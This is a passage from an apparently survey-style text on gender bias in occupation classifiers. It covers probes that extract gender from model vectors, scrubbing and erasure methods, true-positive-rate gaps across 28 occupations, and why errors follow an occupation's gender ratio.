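General training on text made gender much easier to extract, but training on occupations then made it harder to extract than from the random network. This makes sense if the vector has to distinguish 28 occupations and pronouns are only of limited help. The figure of 4.12 is an average of ten training runs with a standard deviation of 1.24, so the same classifier can leak quite different amounts from one run to another. The scrubbed version varied much less (0.14), but its compression is still well above 1. Orgad and colleagues also compared these scores with performance gaps, which is a separate question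 from whether the vectors contain gender.

Model size seems to matter less than one might expect. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) reports probes on user profiles from question-and-answer websites. On Stack Overflow profiles, the probes predicted gender with 74.2 per cent accuracy from the vectors of BERT, a model of RoBERTa's generation, and 74.1 per cent from those of Llama 3.1 8B, which is many times larger. Comparing the two models on the same profiles is fair, but it is hard to judge how much either one leaks gender without knowing the share of men among the users.

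### Leakage from models trained for other tasks

Elazar and Goldberg's experiment made leakage from text classifiers a standard concern. They tested whether a network would encode race, gender or age when its task had nothing to do with them. One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a happy or an unhappy emoji, which they had deleted. The other was to predict whether the tweet had mentioned another user. Neither label was correlated with a protected attribute in their data, so encoding these attributes would not have helped the network with either task.

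They trained a small recurrent network, which processes words in order, on about 160,000 messages. Then they froze it and trained a probe, which they call an attacker, to predict the attribute from its vectors. They repeated this with a skewed version of the data, in which, for example, 80 per cent of the messages with one label came from men and 80 per cent of those with the other label came from women. They still trained and tested the attacker on balanced data. The table gives the attacker's accuracy, with 50 per cent as chance. For comparison, the first column of figures gives the accuracy of a network trained directly to predict the attribute.

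| Task and attribute | Trained on the attribute | Balanced data | Skewed data | Balanced data, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 73.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 73.8% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 59.7% | 57.3% |

Every attribute leaked even when the data were balanced. The most likely reason is that features useful for the task, such as slang, also differ between groups. Skewed data increased the leakage by nine points for emojis and race but by almost nothing for age. Occupation data are normally skewed.

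Elazar and Goldberg also tested DeepMoji, a published network trained on 1.2 billion messages to choose among 64 emojis. A classifier trained on its vectors predicted race with 84.7 per cent accuracy, gender with 67.2 and age with 67.1, about as well as networks trained directly to predict those attributes.

The last column of the table comes from an attempt to prevent the leak. Elazar and Goldberg trained a second network, called an adversary, to predict the protected attribute from the vectors, while training the main network to do its task and make the adversary fail. In the emoji task, the vectors still leaked race, even though the adversary's accuracy at predicting it fell to 49.0 per cent. When the researchers froze the main network and trained a new attacker of the same design on the same messages, it reached 56.0 per cent, and 59.7 per cent on messages not used in the adversarial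 training.

An adversary's failure during training shows only that it couldn't keep up with a network that was being trained against it. An attacker is trained on fixed vectors, for as long as necessary. Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the main network had merely overfitted, hiding race in its training messages but not in others. It hadn't, since attackers also succeeded on the training messages. Larger adversaries, stronger penalties and the use of several adversaries all helped in some settings, and the best result for emojis and race was 54.8 per cent, but nothing removed the leak in every setting. Elazar and Goldberg advised ignoring the adversary's score and always training a new attacker afterwards.

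The race figures need some caution because software inferred the labels from where users lived and which words they used. The labels therefore partly reflect dialect, and Elazar and Goldberg call this an extreme case. The gender and age labels are better because annotators took them from LinkedIn profiles, but they cover only 436 users with up to 1,000 messages each. If the same user's messages appeared in both the training and the test data, some of an attacker's accuracy could have come from recognising individual writers.

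### The answer depends on the vector

Elazar and Goldberg's network produced a single vector for each message, but a modern language model computes one for every token in every layer. Companies that store vectors for search or monitoring must choose which to keep. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined two common choices in Llama 3.1 8B, which they had trained to summarise hospital stays from discharge notes. One was the vector of the last token before the summary, and the other was the average of the vectors of all the tokens in the prompt.

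Researchers trained probes to predict the patient's race as the hospital had recorded it, with five groups of equal size, so chance was 20 per cent. Each patient's notes went entirely into either the training or the test data, so the probes could not succeed by recognising the patient. With ordinary training, a linear probe scored 23.0 per cent on the last-token vector. After adversarial training directed at that vector, a linear probe scored 20.3 per cent and a neural network 20.6, both indistinguishable from chance. On the averaged vector from the same model, a linear probe still scored about 32 per cent. With the adversary directed at the averaged vector instead, the lowest score was still 30.8 per cent.

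The difference was larger for gender, where chance was 50 per cent. Before any adversarial training, a linear probe scored 76.9 per cent on the last-token vector and 99.7 per cent on the average. The adversary, again directed at the last token, lowered the last-token score to 70.0 per cent and left the score on the average at 99.5. Liu and colleagues suggest that averaging gathers cues from many tokens, while the last token's vector mainly helps the model begin its summary. The notes presumably contain words such as *she* and *husband* throughout.

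Even when a model's vector passed the test, its output could still reveal race. Liu and colleagues trained another classifier to guess race from the summaries, and it was right 29.9 per cent of the time for the model whose last-token vector had passed. It did about as well (29.8 per cent) on summaries written by doctors, so the model was not adding anything unusual. When a language model writes, it uses the vectors of all the earlier tokens, not just the last one. The argument that a decision cannot depend on gender if no probe can find gender in the vector holds only when the decision uses only that vector. This is true of Orgad and colleagues' occupation classifier but not of a language model that reads a résumé and writes an assessment.

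These results come from clinical notes and one type of summary. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern for race in the last-token vector of a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They also found that the leak could return as adversarial training continued. Between steps 1,200 and 2,000, the neural probe's score on the last-token vector rose from 20.6 to 22.8 per cent.

### Encoded is not the same as used

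A classifier may not use gender in its predictions even when a probe can detect it in the classifier's vectors. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests in which probes extracted a property with high accuracy even though the model did not need it for its task.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) describes messages to the language model Llama 3.2 3B that were signed with men's or women's names. A linear probe on the model's internal vectors could tell the two kinds of name apart with up to 71.7 per cent accuracy, but the names had no effect on the model's answers. Wording more typical of women or of men was easier to detect in the vectors than the names were, and it did change the answers.

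To find out whether a model uses an attribute, researchers can erase it from the vectors and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed this test on BERT, which predicts words from their context. To erase a property, they trained a linear probe to predict it, giving a direction $w$ (of length 1) along which the vectors differ. They then removed that direction from every vector $h$:

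$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w.$$

Afterwards $h' \cdot w = 0$ for every text, so this probe always gives the same answer. A new probe may find another direction, so they repeated the procedure until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. Finally, they passed the altered vectors to the rest of the model and measured how well it predicted words.

Probes could identify the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always giving the more common answer. Yet erasing this information slightly raised BERT's accuracy at predicting words, from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Erasing part of speech, divided into 12 categories, lowered it from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure reduced word-prediction accuracy, although six is a small sample for judging a correlation.

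Erasing a property from a model's vectors can also lower performance by damaging the vectors in general. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They also gave the erased property back to the model as a separate input and checked whether its performance recovered. In the test with 12 parts of speech, removing random directions lowered accuracy only to 89.7 per cent, and returning the erased information restored the original performance.

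The test depends on how well the erasure works, and the original method turned out to be crude. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments and compared the original method with LEACE and with mean projection, which removes only the directions between the categories' average vectors. For a finer scheme of 45 parts of speech, the original method needed 765 projections on vectors with only 768 entries. BERT's accuracy was 94.1 per cent before any removal.

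| Erasure method | Accuracy after erasing part of speech | Accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Original (repeated projection) | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 71.0% | 94.0% |

With the original method, random removal did more harm than removing part-of-speech information, so the drop to 14.6 per cent is not evidence that BERT uses that information. Random removal also did more harm in one of the other two experiments. The newer methods do provide clear evidence, because random removal had almost no effect, while erasing part-of-speech information lowered the score by more than 20 points.

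Binary gender should be easier to erase cleanly than 45 parts of speech, because mean projection removes only one direction when there are two categories. The greater difficulty with biographies is that gender and occupation are correlated. If researchers estimate the gender direction from biographies in which most nurses are women, it will partly separate nurses from surgeons, and removing it will make nurses harder to recognise even if the classifier never used gender. Estimating the direction from equal numbers of men and women in each occupation avoids the simplest form of this error, but doesn't help with words such as *pediatric*, which indicate both a specialty and a gender.

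*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) shows the problem in language models that choose between pronouns. Using LEACE to erase a direction for occupational stereotypes made the models rely less on the stereotype that plumbers are men, as intended. But it also made them rely less on factual information about the person's gender, which they needed to choose the correct pronoun.

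Unchanged predictions are easier to interpret, but they don't prove that the model ignores gender. After LEACE, a non-linear probe could still recover gender almost fully, so the rest of the model may also be able to use it if it is non-linear. Overall accuracy can also stay the same when predictions change. A classifier that used gender to recognise more female nurses and fewer male ones could stop doing this and be just as accurate overall, so the test has to compare predictions for men and women separately within each occupation.

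## Does an occupation classifier make more errors on the minority gender?

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the TPRs of women and men in each of the 28 occupations and found that their classifiers usually missed a larger share of the minority gender. The bag-of-words classifier's TPR gap was generally negative in occupations with few women and positive in those with few men when names and pronouns were left in. The gap-share correlation summarizes this pattern. It is 1 if the gap rises in a straight line with the percentage of women in the occupation, and 0 if the two have no linear relation. The researchers trained each of their three classifiers twice, once on the full biographies and once on the scrubbed ones.

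| Representation | Correlation, full biographies | Correlation, scrubbed biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The correlation falls a little after scrubbing, but 28 occupations are too few to conclude much from the drop. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.74 across 28 occupations is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.87.

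Even when the correlation is high, a classifier can do better on the minority gender in some occupations. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, trained a bag-of-words classifier on the corpus. It recognised female pastors 1.3 percentage points more often than male ones, although only about 24 per cent of the pastors were women.

### What scrubbing changed

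Halving every gap would leave the correlation exactly as it was, so the size of the gaps needs a separate measure. De-Arteaga and colleagues give only charts of how far scrubbing narrowed the gaps and of accuracy, which stayed roughly the same. Many of the same researchers published figures for a similar classifier, a one-layer neural network on a bag of words. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, summarise the gaps by their root mean square (RMS),

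$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{y} \mathrm{Gap}_y^2},$$

which ignores the direction of each gap and gives large gaps extra weight.

| | Full biographies | Scrubbed biographies |
|---|---|---|
| RMS TPR gap | 17.3 points | 11.1 points |
| Largest TPR gap | 51.1 points | 38.5 points |
| TPR averaged over occupations | 78.8% | 78.5% |

Scrubbing therefore removed about a third of the RMS gap with almost no loss of accuracy, but the two genders' TPRs still differed by 38.5 points in at least one occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to the curtain that orchestras use in blind auditions. Many orchestras also put down a carpet, because a jury that can't see the candidates can still hear their shoes.

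Scrubbing also has to cover the biographies the classifier reads once it is in use. Given full biographies, the network trained on scrubbed ones put much more weight on *she* than the network trained with pronouns did. Although *she* never appeared in its training biographies, the network had started from pretrained word embeddings, in which *she* presumably lies close to words such as *women* that it had learned to use.

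Chen and colleagues also found a positive gap-share correlation in two newer models, BERT and its variant ALBERT. The RMS gaps were smaller, at 7.5 and 7.9 points respectively, but the task was easier because the researchers kept the first sentence of each biography and blanked out only the job title, as in "Alice is a _ working at a hospital". Both models were more than 95 per cent accurate, which left little room for a gap, so the smaller gaps are poor evidence that BERT treats men and women more equally than a bag-of-words classifier does.

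### From a gap to a smaller share

Women were 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data. The bag-of-words classifier, with names and pronouns available, recognised 54.5 per cent of the female surgeons and 71 per cent of the male ones. Out of 1,000 surgeons, it would find about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men, so women would be 11.6 per cent of the surgeons it found.

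The researchers prove that this always happens when the minority has the lower TPR. Let $\pi$ be the share of gender $g$ in occupation $y$. If $\pi < 0.5$ and the TPR for $g$ is lower than the TPR for the other gender, $g'$, then

$$P(G = g \mid Y = \hat{Y} = y) < \pi,$$

that is, the minority's share of the people correctly found is smaller than its share of the occupation. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(G = g \mid Y = \hat{Y} = y) = \pi \cdot \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_{g}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}_{g} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{TPR}_{g'}}.$$

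The denominator of the fraction is a weighted average of the two TPRs. If $\mathrm{TPR}_g$ is the lower one, the average is higher than $\mathrm{TPR}_g$, so the fraction is less than 1 and the product is less than $\pi$. ∎

Whichever group has the lower TPR makes up a smaller share of the people correctly identified than of the profession. The proof doesn't use the condition $\pi < 0.5$, which only ensures that this loss makes an existing imbalance worse. If men had the lower TPR among surgeons, the surgeons correctly identified would be more balanced than the profession.

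The drop in women's share depends on the ratio of the two TPRs. The ratio of women to men among the surgeons is 0.171. Multiplying it by 0.545/0.71 gives a ratio of 0.131 among the correctly classified surgeons, so women make up 11.6 per cent of that group. If the TPRs were 78.5 and 95 per cent, the gap would still be 16.5 points, but women's share would be 12.4 per cent.

The theorem covers only correct classifications, so it doesn't determine how many women a recruiter will see. A search for surgeons also returns people the classifier has wrongly labelled as surgeons, and their gender mix could offset the loss of women or add to it.

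De-Arteaga and colleagues also draw a moral conclusion, using the idea from political philosophy that people have a duty not to compound past injustice by acting on its results. If women are rare among surgeons because of past discrimination, a classifier that makes them even rarer among the candidates it finds may count as indirect discrimination. This conclusion depends on the history of the profession, which the theorem doesn't address.

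### Swapping the pronouns

A TPR gap could come from the classifier's reaction to *she* and *he* or from other differences between women's and men's biographies. To isolate the effect of explicit gender indicators, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the remaining indicators, so that *she* became *he* and *Mr* became *Ms*, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5 per cent of the biographies with the bag of words, 12.2 per cent with word embeddings and 4.6 per cent with the neural network. Deleting the names may account for some of these changes, because the original texts used for comparison still had them.

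They then looked at people whom the bag-of-words classifier got wrong before the swap and right after it. These were the commonest confusions:

| Person | Actual occupation | Predicted before the swap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | paralegal | attorney | 7.1% |
| Man | interior designer | architect | 4.7% |
| Man | dietitian | professor | 4.3% |
| Man | interior designer | photographer | 3.5% |
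| Man | yoga teacher | teacher | 3.3% |
| Woman | rapper | model | 14.7% |
| Woman | pastor | teacher | 8.5% |
| Woman | software engineer | professor | 6.5% |
| Woman | surgeon | professor | 4.8% |
| Woman | surgeon | physician | 3.8% |

In every row, the occupation the classifier wrongly predicted has a larger share of the person's own gender than their true occupation does. The classifier labeled a male paralegal an attorney, and changing only his pronouns corrected the error.

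The percentages don't seem to match their definition. De-Arteaga and colleagues define them as shares of all the people in that occupation and of that gender whose prediction the swap corrected, so they should add up to 100 per cent for each occupation. For male paralegals, though, they add up to at most 92.9 per cent, because attorneys account for 7.1 per cent and each of the other 26 wrong answers for at most 3.3 per cent. The figures may instead be shares of all the men or women in the occupation, so the direction of the confusions is safer to rely on than their exact size.

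A swap shows what the classifier would predict if the same biography used the other gender's pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that this is a different question from what it would predict if the subject were of the other gender, since a male Nancy Lee might have had a different career and described it differently. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, doubt that the second question makes sense as researchers usually pose it. They argue that much of what people call the effects of sex, such as the treatment and expectations that come with being a woman, is part of what being a woman means socially, so there is no separate trait to switch while holding everything else fixed. This is a serious objection to reading a swap test as a measure of discrimination, but the test can still measure how the classifier responds to a few changed words,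 because that response is well defined.

To compare the two approaches, Chen and colleagues gave the classifier a female and a male version of every biography, then subtracted the male TPR from the female TPR for each occupation. For BERT, the RMS of these swap gaps was 1.5 points, compared with 7.5 points for the ordinary gaps between actual women and men. For ALBERT, the figures were 2.6 and 7.9 points.

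The researchers also tested a bag-of-words classifier with the weights of all the explicit gender indicators set to zero. The swap gap became exactly zero in every occupation, because the two versions of a biography were now identical to the classifier, but the ordinary gap remained in most occupations. A classifier can therefore pass a swap test and still identify women's and men's occupations correctly at different rates.

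The two measures can even have opposite signs. With its original weights, the bag-of-words classifier recognised slightly more of the female pastors than of the male ones, but female pronouns lowered a pastor's chance of being recognised by 8.8 points. Something else in the women's biographies must have offset this effect. Among DJs, women's TPR was 11.5 points lower than men's, although female pronouns made almost no difference (0.8 points in women's favour).

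### If the selection repeats

A loss of three percentage points among surgeons may look tolerable. De-Arteaga and colleagues were more worried about people who meet such classifiers again and again, and simulated this for their neural network. In each round, only the people whom the classifier had correctly identified went on to the next. If $\pi_t$ is the share of gender $g$ in round $t$, the next share is

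$$\pi_{t+1} = \frac{\pi_t\,\mathrm{TPR}_g}{\pi_t\,\mathrm{TPR}_g + (1-\pi_t)\,(\mathrm{TPR}_g - \mathrm{Gap}_t)}, \qquad \mathrm{Gap}_t = \beta_1 \pi_t + \beta_0 .$$

The published formula adds the gap, but by the researchers' definition, the other gender's TPR is $\mathrm{TPR}_g$ minus the gap. They fitted a line to the occupations' gaps and gender shares to get $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$. The line gives only the difference between the two TPRs. A gap of −0.2 could mean TPRs of 0.6 and 0.8 or 0.7 and 0.9, so they plotted a range of outcomes. The minority's share kept shrinking over ten rounds.

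If the TPRs for surgeons stayed at 54.5 per cent for women and 71 per cent for men, women's share would fall from 14.6 per cent to 4.4 per cent after five rounds and 1.2 per cent after ten. In the simulation, the decline accelerates because the gap between the TPRs widens as women's share falls.

Unlike in the simulation, new people join real professions, and surgeons whom a search tool misses remain surgeons. A less obvious weakness is that the straight line describes different occupations at one moment, but the simulation uses it to predict a single occupation over time. That works only if a change in the share of women would itself change the gap, and whether it would depends on why errors follow gender ratios. The simulation illustrates how small losses could accumulate, but it is not a forecast of the number of female surgeons.

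### Training a model on its own biographies

Bias can also pass from one language model to later ones, because models now write many biographies, some of which will end up in later models' training data. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, August 2026) tested how this affects the TPR gaps of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters.

The researchers first trained the model on 27,752 human-written biographies from the Bias in Bios corpus, with equal numbers from each occupation. Then, in each of five rounds, the model wrote new biographies and trained on them. In one version, it continued human-written biographies from their first 30 tokens, so it wrote about half of the text. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written examples. After each round, the researchers tested the model on human-written biographies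 it had not trained on. It had to choose between the person's occupation and one fixed alternative, such as "nurse" or "physician", so guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

| Round | RMS gap, continued biographies | Accuracy | RMS gap, whole biographies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 80.1% | 13.2 | 80.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 80.8% | 16.4 | 78.8% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 79.7% | 18.8 | 78.9% |
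| 3 | 15.9 | 80.5% | 15.6 | 77.8% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 81.9% | 13.9 | 76.5% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 77.4% | 13.5 | 71.7% |

The gap grew by about half when the model continued human biographies. When it wrote whole biographies, the gap rose for two rounds and then fell almost to its starting level.

The gap may have fallen simply because the model was getting worse. By round 5 its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had dropped from 42.1 to 24.6 per cent, about what guessing among the four options would give, and a model that guesses occupations at random has no TPR gap. A further experiment supports this explanation. When Proskurina and colleagues restarted from the same model in each round and changed only the training text, general knowledge declined less, accuracy in round 5 was 81.8 per cent, and the gap for whole biographies was still 18.9 points. Repeated training on the human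 biographies kept the gap between 11.3 and 13.2 points, so extra training alone doesn't explain the increase.

The researchers call the effect "fairness collapse" and argue that it appears before the usual signs of a deteriorating model. The first round supports this, since with continued biographies the gap rose by 2.7 points while the MMLU score hardly changed. But the biggest jump came in round 4, when the MMLU score had already fallen to 33.8 per cent, which was itself a clear sign of deterioration.

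With continued biographies, some gaps grew and others shrank. Women's advantage among nurses rose from 8.8 to 42.8 points, and men's advantage among attorneys rose from 20.5 to 49.0. Men's 4.4-point advantage among surgeons disappeared. Proskurina and colleagues mention interior designers as a case of amplification. Women's advantage there rose from 30.1 points to 49.3 by round 4, but then fell to 20.7.

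Qwen2.5-0.5B is very small by current standards, and the researchers acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. They don't indicate how much the figures would vary if they repeated the whole process, which matters because gaps in single occupations can be very unstable.

### How stable is a measured gap?

Jourdan, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, drew 200 random samples from the corpus, 50 at each of four sizes (10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies). Each sample kept the original share of each gender in each occupation. For each sample, they trained DistilBERT on 70 per cent of the biographies and tested it on the rest.

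Most of the models recognised male surgeons more often than female ones. In some of the smaller samples they recognised female surgeons more often, and the gap ranged from roughly 40 points against women to 30 points in their favour, although neither the model nor the occupation had changed between samples. A sample of 10,000 contains 51 female surgeons, of whom about 15 end up in the test data, so a single biography moves their TPR by more than six points. A company that trained one classifier on 10,000 biographies and measured one gap could easily be wrong about which gender the classifier disadvantages.

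For small samples, Jourdan and colleagues recommend group parity, which compares the share of all women whom the classifier labels as surgeons with the share of all men. This advice is questionable because group parity, though it did vary less than other measures, doesn't measure errors. About 1 per cent of the women in the corpus are surgeons and about 5 per cent of the men, so a classifier that made no errors would have a group parity gap of about four percentage points. The researchers also warn that stability can't replace choosing a measure that fits the purpose. Their other recommendation, to train several models and report the spread of results, is easier to accept.

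Summary figures such as the RMS gap also exaggerate differences between groups, especially when some groups are small, as *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) describes. Chance errors in the individual gaps can be positive or negative, but squaring makes them all positive, so they add up instead of cancelling out. The rappers are an extreme case. A test set contains so few female rappers that a classifier with a true TPR of 70 per cent for both genders would typically show a gap of about eight points by chance. Chance error inflates the RMS gaps that Romanov and colleagues report, but it affects the full and the scrubbed biographies about equally, so it can't explain why scrubbing made the gaps smaller.

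Women are 49.5 per cent of the physicians in the data that Jourdan and colleagues used, so the researchers expected either no gap or one that favoured men. Even with 120,000 biographies, however, the models recognised female physicians more often than male ones. Giving everyone the same first name (Camille) and the same pronouns raised women's true positive rate relative to men's for both surgeons and physicians. This narrowed the gap for surgeons but widened the one for physicians, which already favoured women.

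Precision moved the opposite way because, without the indicators, the models labelled more women as surgeons and physicians. They correctly identified more of the women who did those jobs, but also mislabelled more who didn't. For nurses, attorneys, architects, poets and software engineers, which gender the model favoured depended on the measure, even with the indicators left in.

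## Why would errors follow the gender ratio of an occupation?

Training a classifier for accuracy alone is enough to produce this pattern if it can infer gender and the rest of the text leaves some doubt about the occupation. If most women in the training data are nurses, labelling an ambiguous biography of a woman "nurse" will usually be right, but it will also mislabel some female surgeons as nurses.

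### Different odds for men and women

Suppose a classifier has to choose between surgeon and nurse, and a single number $x$ sums up the evidence in the text apart from any gender cues. If $x$ doesn't depend on gender within an occupation, Bayes' theorem gives the odds for a person of gender $g$:

$$\frac{P(\text{surgeon} \mid x, g)}{P(\text{nurse} \mid x, g)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{surgeon})}{p(x \mid \text{nurse})} \times \frac{P(\text{surgeon} \mid g)}{P(\text{nurse} \mid g)}$$

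The first fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures how much better the text fits a surgeon than a nurse. The second is the odds that the person is a surgeon rather than a nurse before anyone reads the text, and these odds differ between men and women. The classifier is right most often if it answers "surgeon" whenever the product of the two fractions is above 1.

As an example, let $x$ follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of +1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses. The likelihood ratio is then $e^{2x}$, so the best threshold for $x$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\text{odds})$. Let the surgeon-to-nurse odds be 4:1 among men and 1:8 among women. (In the Bias in Bios corpus they are about 6.5:1 and 1:8.7.) The threshold is −0.69 for men and +1.04 for women, and the TPRs for surgeons are

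$$\Phi(1 + 0.69) \approx 0.95 \text{ for men}, \qquad \Phi(1 - 1.04) \approx 0.48 \text{ for women},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$.

In a group of 28 male surgeons, 7 male nurses, 3 female surgeons and 24 female nurses, the odds of being a surgeon rather than a nurse are 4:1 for men and 1:8 for women. The group has 31 people in each occupation, so if gender is completely hidden, the odds are 1:1 for everyone, the threshold is 0 and every TPR is 0.84.

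| | Correct, gender known | Correct, gender hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 95% | 84% |
| Female surgeons | 48% | 84% |
| Male nurses | 62% | 84% |
| Female nurses | 98% | 84% |
| Everyone | 90% | 84% |

The minority gender does worse in both occupations, but using gender raises overall accuracy by six points. If a man and a woman both have biographies with $x = 0.5$, which favours "surgeon" by 2.7 to 1, the probability of being a surgeon is 92 per cent for the man and 25 per cent for the woman.

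With 28 occupations, errors depend on how an occupation's share of women compares with the shares in similar occupations. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that their network may use gender to tell apart similar occupations with very different gender ratios, such as physician and surgeon. They also found that it gave weight to the word *women* in occupations with almost no TPR gap, so using gender doesn't always produce a gap. This is one reason to expect the correlation between TPR gap and share of women to be high but not perfect.

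The gap also depends on how much doubt the text leaves about the occupation. If the means in the example were +2 and −2 and the odds stayed the same, the TPRs for surgeons would be 99 per cent for men and 93 per cent for women, a gap of 6 points instead of 47.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove a general version of this result for scores that predict a yes-or-no outcome $Y$ from features $X$. Their separation gap measures how far the average score of people with the same true outcome differs between groups $A$. For the most accurate possible score, it is at least $C \cdot Q$, where

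$$C = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X, A]}{\mathrm{Var}[Y]}, \qquad Q = \mathbb{E}_A\,\lvert P(Y=1) - P(Y=1 \mid A) \rvert .$$

$C$ is the share of the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once the features and the group are known, and $Q$ is the variation in base rates between groups. The bound is zero if the features determine $Y$ or if the base rates are equal.

The bound does not depend on the amount of training data. Liu and colleagues checked this with a logistic regression that predicts which of 48,842 Americans earn more than $50,000 a year. As they added training examples, the model became more accurate, but its separation gap did not shrink.

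### When the text only hints at gender

Scrubbing a biography only partly hides gender. Suppose that every text in the example contains a cue, such as a mention of softball, that points to the right gender with a fixed probability and is otherwise unrelated to occupation. The best classifier then uses one threshold for texts with a "male" cue and another for texts with a "female" cue.

| Cue is right | TPR, male surgeons | TPR, female surgeons | Gap |
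|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0 |
| 70% | 85.6% | 80.1% | −5.5 points |
| 90% | 90.6% | 65.0% | −25.6 points |
| 100% | 95.5% | 48.4% | −47.1 points |

A weak cue does much less damage than a strong one. The 90 per cent cue also harms people of either gender, because the classifier recognises only 62 per cent of surgeons whose text has a "female" cue, including men.

The gap also depends on how the cues are distributed across biographies. If 40 per cent of biographies revealed gender for certain and the rest gave no hint, guesses would still be right 70 per cent of the time, but the gap would be 18.8 points instead of 5.5. A few revealing biographies can therefore account for most of a gap.

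In the biography experiments, scrubbing lowered the accuracy of guessing gender to 68 per cent but left about two thirds of the RMS gap. Even the uneven version of the example would leave only about 40 per cent of it. The comparison is rough, because the example has two occupations and a perfect classifier, but it suggests that occupation odds are not the only cause.

### Rival causes

If the training data contain equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, gender no longer helps predict occupation. The explanation from odds therefore predicts that balancing the data this way will close the gap, while other explanations predict a different result.

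| Cause | Effect of balancing within occupations |
|---|---|
| Different occupation odds | The gap closes |
| Too few examples of the minority gender | The gap closes if researchers add minority biographies; discarding majority ones mainly makes the majority's TPR worse |
| Different specialisations | The gap narrows, but remains where one gender's specialties resemble another occupation |
| Text less informative about one gender | The gap remains |
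| Pretrained associations | The gap remains in a pretrained model but not in one trained from scratch |

A classifier that has seen few biographies of female surgeons may not have learned what they look like. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this happens during training. It splits the loss, which training minimises, into $L = L_1 + L_0$, where $L_1$ is the majority's part and $L_0$ is the minority's. When the minority is small, $L_0$ barely affects the direction in which the model's weights move, so the model first approaches a "stereotypical" predictor, one that fits only the majority.

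In an image experiment with a minority of about 3 per cent, a predictor was first fitted to the majority alone and then trained on all the data. The final weights differed from the starting ones by only 0.6 per cent, but reaching them took an average of 469 passes through the data, and many developers would have stopped earlier.

If scarcity causes the gap, collecting more biographies in the same proportions should shrink it, whereas a gap caused by unequal odds should stay, as it did in the income data. Oversampling is a weaker test because it adds little new information. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) tried it in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, where models predicted where each of 471 homeless people would be housed. The records covered about four men for every woman, and adding synthetic records of women did not consistently improve accuracy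 or fairness. However, with 15 per cent of the records set aside for testing, the test set would have included only about 14 women.

Men and women in the same occupation may specialise differently. If female surgeons work with children more often than male surgeons do, and *children* is also common in nurses' biographies, the women's biographies will look less like a typical surgeon's. Suppose this lowered the average of $x$ for female surgeons from 1 to 0.5. With the threshold at 0 for everyone, their TPR would be 69 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for men, even though the classifier made no use of gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues didn't label people's specialties, so their experiments can't separate this cause from differences in how men and women describe the same work.

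Women's biographies may give a classifier less information. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of business graduates on LinkedIn in which women described their achievements more modestly than men and were less likely to fill in the free-text fields. But less informative text should lower women's TPR in nearly every occupation, including nursing, where the classifiers recognised women more often than men. It can add to some gaps, but it can't explain why their direction follows the gender ratio.

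If a classifier is less accurate for women, one way to test whether their texts are harder to classify is to train a separate model on each group and check whether the women's model is also less accurate. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) compared the difference in error between two such models with the difference between groups when one model serves both. They analysed simple linear models and tested the theory on artificial data and images of digits. The shared model sometimes had the larger difference even when the groups were the same size, so balancing group sizes alone doesn't guarantee equal errors.

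A pretrained language model such as RoBERTa may already link nursing with women before it is trained on the biographies. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether this matters by training RoBERTa on scrubbed biographies, once from its pretrained weights and once from random weights. The pretrained version was more accurate (86.3 per cent against 80.4), but both versions had nearly the same pattern of gender gaps across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93. When they instead removed gender associations from the pretrained word vectors, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one.

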